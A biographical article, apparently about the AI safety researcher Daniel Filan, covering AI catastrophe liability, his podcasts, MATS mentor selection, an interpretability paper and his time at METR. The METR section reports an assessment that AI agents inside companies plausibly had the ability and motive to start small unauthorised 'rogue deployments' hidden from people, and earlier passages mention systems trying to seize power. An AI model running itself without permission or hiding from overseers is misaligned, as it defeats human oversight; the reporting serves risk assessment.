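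The proposal is weakest where there are no near misses. Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do terrible damage and get away with it, so there would be no smaller failures to sue over. Weil thought some systems would try to seize power and fail, while others would pursue a narrow goal regardless of whether they were caught. Companies would only have to expect lawsuits over such failures, so in principle none need reach court. But he admitted that some kinds of catastrophe may have no near misses, and that those would need other policies. Companies might also learn to prevent the failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger.

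Filan asked how big a legal change all this would be. Weil's answer had several parts:

| Change | Who could make it | Weil's view of the chances |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers of some AI systems pay for harm even if they were careful | Courts or legislatures | Mildly optimistic about courts |
| Allow punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness | Courts or legislatures | Courts unlikely to do it |
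| Require liability insurance | Legislatures | Not a big step for legislators |
| Count the value of a victim's life to the victim | State legislatures | Not a big step for legislators |

The last change addresses the fact that, in almost every US state, damages for a death leave out the loss to the person who died. Read literally, the law would award nothing for a quick, painless extinction, since there would be no medical bills and no surviving relatives. Weil did not expect a court to follow that logic. He was more worried about politics, because legislatures almost never make suing easier. He wanted the idea ready for when they were considering harsher measures such as bans. He was still presenting the framework in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

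### Filan's own case for liability

In *Why I like AI doom liability*, an undated LessWrong draft that cites Weil's 2024 paper, Filan calls such liability his favourite approach to AI regulation. He published the draft as rough notes, hoping readers would either support the policy or tell him what was wrong with it.

Much of the draft follows Weil, but Filan puts more weight on distrust of government. He thinks officials know less than companies do about actual conditions and may be trying to look good or gain power. He also thinks criminal and regulatory law have done more to violate people's rights than civil lawsuits have. Filan also likes that the proposal doesn't require people to agree on how dangerous AI is, since developers would pay a lot if their systems were dangerous and nothing if they were harmless.

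This works only if smaller disasters come before the big one. Filan finds that plausible because he expects a "slow takeoff", in which AI abilities grow gradually. Gradual progress makes it more likely that a clumsy system will misbehave before a skilful one, but it doesn't ensure that people will notice the failure, trace it to a developer and sue. Filan had pressed Weil on much the same weakness.

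Filan admits that he has no principled answer to the problem that AI research also benefits people who don't pay for it. When a developer gives away a model, anyone can use or study it, and some of that study may make AI safer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received none of these benefits would probably stop giving away its largest models. Filan isn't sure whether that would be bad.

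In the replies in *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed*, Filan noted that the policy would not restrain a government that built advanced AI, and might make it relatively cheaper for governments to do so. The commenter utilistrutil suggested making governments liable too. Filan answered that US governments can generally be sued only with their consent, and that the threat of damages works on organisations that seek profit, which governments probably don't. He also proposed limiting the lawsuits to fairly large disasters to discourage frivolous claims.

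Ben Millwood objected that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a gamble with an even chance of tripling its value or causing an enormous disaster. Its shareholders end up with either $150 billion or nothing, an average of $75 billion, so they profit on average however large the damages are. Filan replied that the law could require insurance for hundreds of billions of dollars. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, an insurer covering all of it would have to charge at least $100 billion, and the gamble would no longer be profitable.

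That is a good answer if anyone will sell the insurance. Weil had told Filan that policies currently tend to stop at around $10 billion, less than a tenth of what Filan has in mind. Until insurers cover far more, the requirement could amount to a ban on the systems it applies to, and Filan would have to defend that ban.

### Closeness to guests

AXRP's first three guests, Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, were all researchers at CHAI, where Filan was doing his PhD. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021) points this out, but Filan's launch post names the guests without mentioning the connection. Gleave and Critch also worked with him on his doctoral research. Later guests included Stephen Casper and Jan Leike, both co-authors of his, and Buck Shlegeris, whom he credits with introducing him to existential risk from AI.

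Some of this is hard to avoid in a small field. In the same 2021 grant report, Gleave wrote that his own lab, CHAI, was the only academic lab so far with a critical mass of technical AI safety researchers. He was also one of the fund's managers, but he took no part in the vote or final discussion on AXRP's grant.

In January 2026 Filan interviewed David Rein of METR about time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. METR's page *Daniel Filan* now lists him as former staff but gives no dates, so it is unclear whether he worked there at the time of the interview. His show notes identify Rein as a METR researcher but don't mention Filan's own connection to METR. He may have disclosed it during the conversation, as he may have done with his CHAI colleagues.

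The topics listed for the Rein episode include some obvious doubts about the measure, such as how realistic the tasks are and whether AI systems are improving only because developers spend more to run them. A list of topics can't show how hard Filan pressed for answers. He did press Weil, returning to the near-miss problem until Weil conceded part of it, but Weil was not a colleague, so that interview is weak evidence of how Filan treats people he has worked with.

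### The Filan Cabinet

Filan released the first episodes of a second podcast, The Filan Cabinet, in September 2022. He told AXRP's listeners about it on 13 October in *New podcast the Filan Cabinet* (2022), saying he would interview "whoever I want to talk to about whatever I want to talk about". He prepares less for these interviews and publishes no transcripts, so that he can release episodes faster. He also hoped the practice would make him a better interviewer on AXRP.

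In the first episode of *The Filan Cabinet*, Carrick Flynn discussed his unsuccessful campaign for a Democratic nomination to Congress, including his policies on pandemics and semiconductor manufacturing. Other early guests were a cryptocurrency developer and a Presbyterian pastor. The podcast has also covered Mormonism, Objectivism and bacteria that may prevent tooth decay.

The Filan Cabinet also covers AI. In September 2023, Holly Elmore explained on the podcast her campaign for governments to pause the development of more powerful AI. One of Filan's questions was what downsides would be worth accepting for a pause (The Filan Cabinet, 2023).

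He later discussed one of those drawbacks on LessWrong. Critics of a pause say that progress would be very fast once it ended, because computers and algorithms would have improved in the meantime. Filan argued that the same applies to responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises that if it sees a particular danger, it will stop building larger models until it has a particular protection. He wondered why he had never heard anyone say so. A commenter called aysja replied that pauses under these policies should be shorter, because companies try to develop protections as they go. Shorter pauses would mean less catching up, so the drawback may well be smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Filan argued only that people should count it against both policies, not that either was better.

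Filan now releases episodes of *The Filan Cabinet* only occasionally, with four in the 20 months after April 2024. One was a conversation about decision theory with Caspar Oesterheld, who has also appeared on AXRP. The eighteenth episode, a travelogue of Filan's holiday in Seattle, came out on 8 December 2025 and was the latest as of March 2026, according to Filan's page for the podcast.

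## Posts at MATS and METR, and the link with FAR.AI

Around the time he finished his PhD, Filan took a job at MATS, helping other people do research. New researchers at MATS, called scholars, spend about ten weeks on a project with their mentor. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the program had 63 scholars and 20 mentors that winter. The following winter, MATS offered scholars a $12,000 stipend and at least an hour a week with their mentor.

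An hour a week leaves most of the work unsupervised, and research managers provide some of the remaining support. MATS's staff profile *Fred Bruford* describes the job as technical guidance and coaching, and its profile *Keivan Navaie* adds professional development. According to Effective Altruism's job listing *Senior Research Manager*, a senior research manager also leads a team of research managers and checks that their scholars reach key milestones.

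METR lists Filan's title at MATS as Senior Research Manager but gives no dates. In September 2024, he told AXRP listeners in *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* that they could apply to MATS and work with past guests such as Alex Turner. His LessWrong posts include a MATS curriculum on AI safety strategy from October 2024 and a post on mentor selection from 10 January 2025. By February 2026 he was at METR. He was therefore probably at MATS from autumn 2024, if not earlier, until some time in 2025 or early 2026. These sources don't show when he became a senior manager or whether he started in a more junior post.

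### How MATS chooses mentors

*MATS mentor selection* gives the most detail about Filan's work at MATS. He was its primary author, and Ryan Kidd, a MATS co-founder, planned and edited it. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of about 223 scholars, but MATS expected to take only 80.

MATS staff aren't experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on what Filan and Kidd call a "chain of trust". MATS picks advisers, the advisers' ratings largely decide who becomes a mentor, the mentors choose scholars, and the scholars often choose the projects. To find advisers, staff listed about 100 people and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The 12 came from AI companies' safety teams, non-profits, policy think tanks and grant-makers. Six worked on interpretability but only one on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason.

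Advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own fields, and recommended how many scholars each should have. They also stated their confidence and declared conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average rating of 7 or more. From those between 5 and 7, it chose people who would broaden the range of research, partly to counter possible biases among the advisers. MATS also used ratings from research managers and earlier scholars to decide how many scholars a returning mentor would get.

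| Research track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Share accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, but people applying to be mentors in that field had the lowest acceptance rate, so the advisers don't seem to have favored their own field. Filan and Kidd don't say whether these applicants had lower ratings or were rejected because there were so many of them and MATS wanted variety. The accepted interpretability mentors had about 2.6 scholars each, more than the mentors in any other track.

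Filan and Kidd admit several compromises. They set the cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, and accepted one latecomer because that person was very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them, and the programme ended up with 77. Filan and Kidd also kept some details secret, which was the compromise readers questioned most. The post was meant to help funders and collaborators trust the process, but it didn't name the advisers or reveal what they had written about anyone.

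One commenter replied that statistics about the advisers' fields and employers were little help in judging them, and asked for names. MATS answered that it had promised anonymity so that advisers could be frank without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. The commenter objected that anonymous peer review is a recent invention with a poor record, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named. MATS later named ten of the twelve, and said the other two had asked to stay anonymous. The ten include Adam Gleave, Buck Shlegeris, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who have all been guests on AXRP.

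Outsiders can use the names to look for gaps and personal ties, but not to tell whether the ratings were any good. MATS could test that by comparing advisers' ratings of new mentors with the ratings scholars later gave those mentors. Filan and Kidd don't report such a comparison.

### Beliefs inside a transformer

Filan also co-wrote an interpretability paper in this period. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) is about how a transformer predicts the next symbol in a sequence. It appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

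Mateusz Piotrowski, who had funding for an extension of the MATS programme, discovered the paper's central algorithm and ran most of the experiments. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, of the research group Simplex, contributed theory and supervision. Filan managed the project and advised on the writing. He probably came to the project through his job, since research managers do much the same work, but he also knew Shai and Riechers from an AXRP interview he released in September 2024.

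The best way to predict a sequence is to keep a belief about the process behind it and update that belief after every symbol. Each update depends on the last. A transformer's attention layer can't do this because it processes all the earlier symbols at once and adds up a contribution from each. The researchers wanted to know what it does instead.

They trained small transformers on sequences from Mess3, a family of random processes with three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits a symbol, which matches its new state with probability α. In one experiment x was 0.15 and α was 0.6, so the process stayed in the same state 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so every possible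 belief about the state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

Piotrowski and colleagues proposed that attention uses a simplified update that treats each symbol as separate evidence:

belief = starting belief + the sum of the symbols' corrections

A symbol's correction is the change it would make to the belief if the observer had seen nothing else. Older symbols matter less because the process may have changed state since. The correction for a symbol n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)^n. When x is 0.15, this factor is 0.55^n, so a symbol three steps back counts about a sixth as much as the latest one.

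Suppose the observer sees only 0s. After the first 0, the full and simplified updates both give the matching state a probability of 60%. After two, the full update gives 73% and the simplified one 75%. After four, they give 81% and 87%. The simplified update overshoots because it adds the whole correction each time, even when earlier symbols have already made the state likely.

To test the idea, the researchers ran every possible input sequence through the trained networks and plotted the internal activity at two points. Right after attention, the activity formed a fractal that matched the simplified beliefs rather than the correct ones. After the next layer, which processes each position separately, the activity closely matched the correct beliefs. The weight that attention gave to older symbols also shrank at the predicted rate, almost regardless of which symbols they were.

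The theory also predicted when a network would fail. When x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.45, for example, the process stays in the same state only 10% of the time, so evidence that it is in a state now is evidence against that state one step later. The corrections must therefore alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, transformers with a single attention head, the unit that does the adding up, learned an incomplete pattern and made worse predictions. Transformers with two heads learned the full solution, using one head for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the matching plots, because the theory identified both the failure and how to fix it.

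Filan had no theory of this kind from which to predict the groups of neurons in his doctoral experiments. In his dissertation he also doubted that networks represent understandable features as directions in their activity, whereas the beliefs here can be decoded from such directions. But the researchers had chosen a very favourable case, because they knew the exact process that generated the data. Nobody has such a description of human language. The simplified formula fits best when α is between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper doesn't fully explain how the later layer corrects the beliefs or why training arrives at this solution. The main results are for networks with one layer, though the ICML version extends them to several.

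### METR

In February 2026, a month after Filan's interview with David Rein, METR listed him as a member of its technical staff working on risk assessment. By June, METR listed him among its former staff. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), risk assessment was one of the organisation's three main areas of work, along with measuring what AI systems can do and testing how well automated monitors watch them.

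In one example of this work, published in May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

The other was METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the assessors considered what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether the agents would attempt something harmful and whether safeguards would stop them. The assessors concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.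 METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR's staff page doesn't connect Filan with either publication, and the progress report doesn't name who wrote the Frontier Risk Report. He left between February and June, so he may have worked on one, both or neither. This kind of assessment partly resembles his earlier idea of a filter to keep dangerous systems out of use. But METR relies on tests, information from the companies and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work, while Filan had hoped to understand the networks' internal workings.

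It is unclear where Filan has worked since METR, or whether AXRP has become his main job. He was still hosting the podcast in August 2026, when he thanked Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and individual patrons for supporting the Lifland episode.

### FAR.AI

Filan has worked with people from FAR.AI and recorded interviews at its events and offices, but there is no evidence that it employed him. Adam Gleave, its chief executive, worked with him on the CoinRun study. In July 2026 the staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, did not list Filan, though it listed Chris Cundy, his co-author on the 2018 paper about people who plan in routines.

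Filan's clearest link with FAR.AI is a workshop where he recorded short interviews for AXRP. FAR.AI brought 160 people to Santa Cruz, California, on 24 and 25 October 2024 to discuss AI safety (*Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024). In *38.0*, Filan introduces his conversation with the researcher Zhijing Jin as one of a series from the workshop. He released episodes 38.0 to 38.8 between November 2024 and March 2025, and the shared number suggests that they all belong to that series. David Duvenaud, the guest on 38.8, also gave a talk at the workshop. The credits for Jin's episode list the Long-Term Future Fund and listeners as its funders, not FAR.AI.

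In his interview with Jin, which lasts about 22 minutes, Filan raised a technical objection. Jin studies language models using methods for finding causes. Filan remembered those methods as depending on randomness, and asked how they could work on a network whose behaviour is completely determined. Jin answered that researchers can change a neuron directly and see what happens, which they can rarely do with a human brain.

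Jin also described an experiment in which language models shared a limited resource in a simulated village. In each round they decided how much to harvest, discussed it with the others and planned for the next round. Many of the models, including some trained for safety, used up the resource early.

Filan recorded the Lifland interview at FAR Labs, FAR.AI's co-working space in Berkeley. Piotrowski and colleagues also thank FAR Labs for its support. People from other organisations work at FAR Labs too, so using the space doesn't mean that someone works for FAR.AI.
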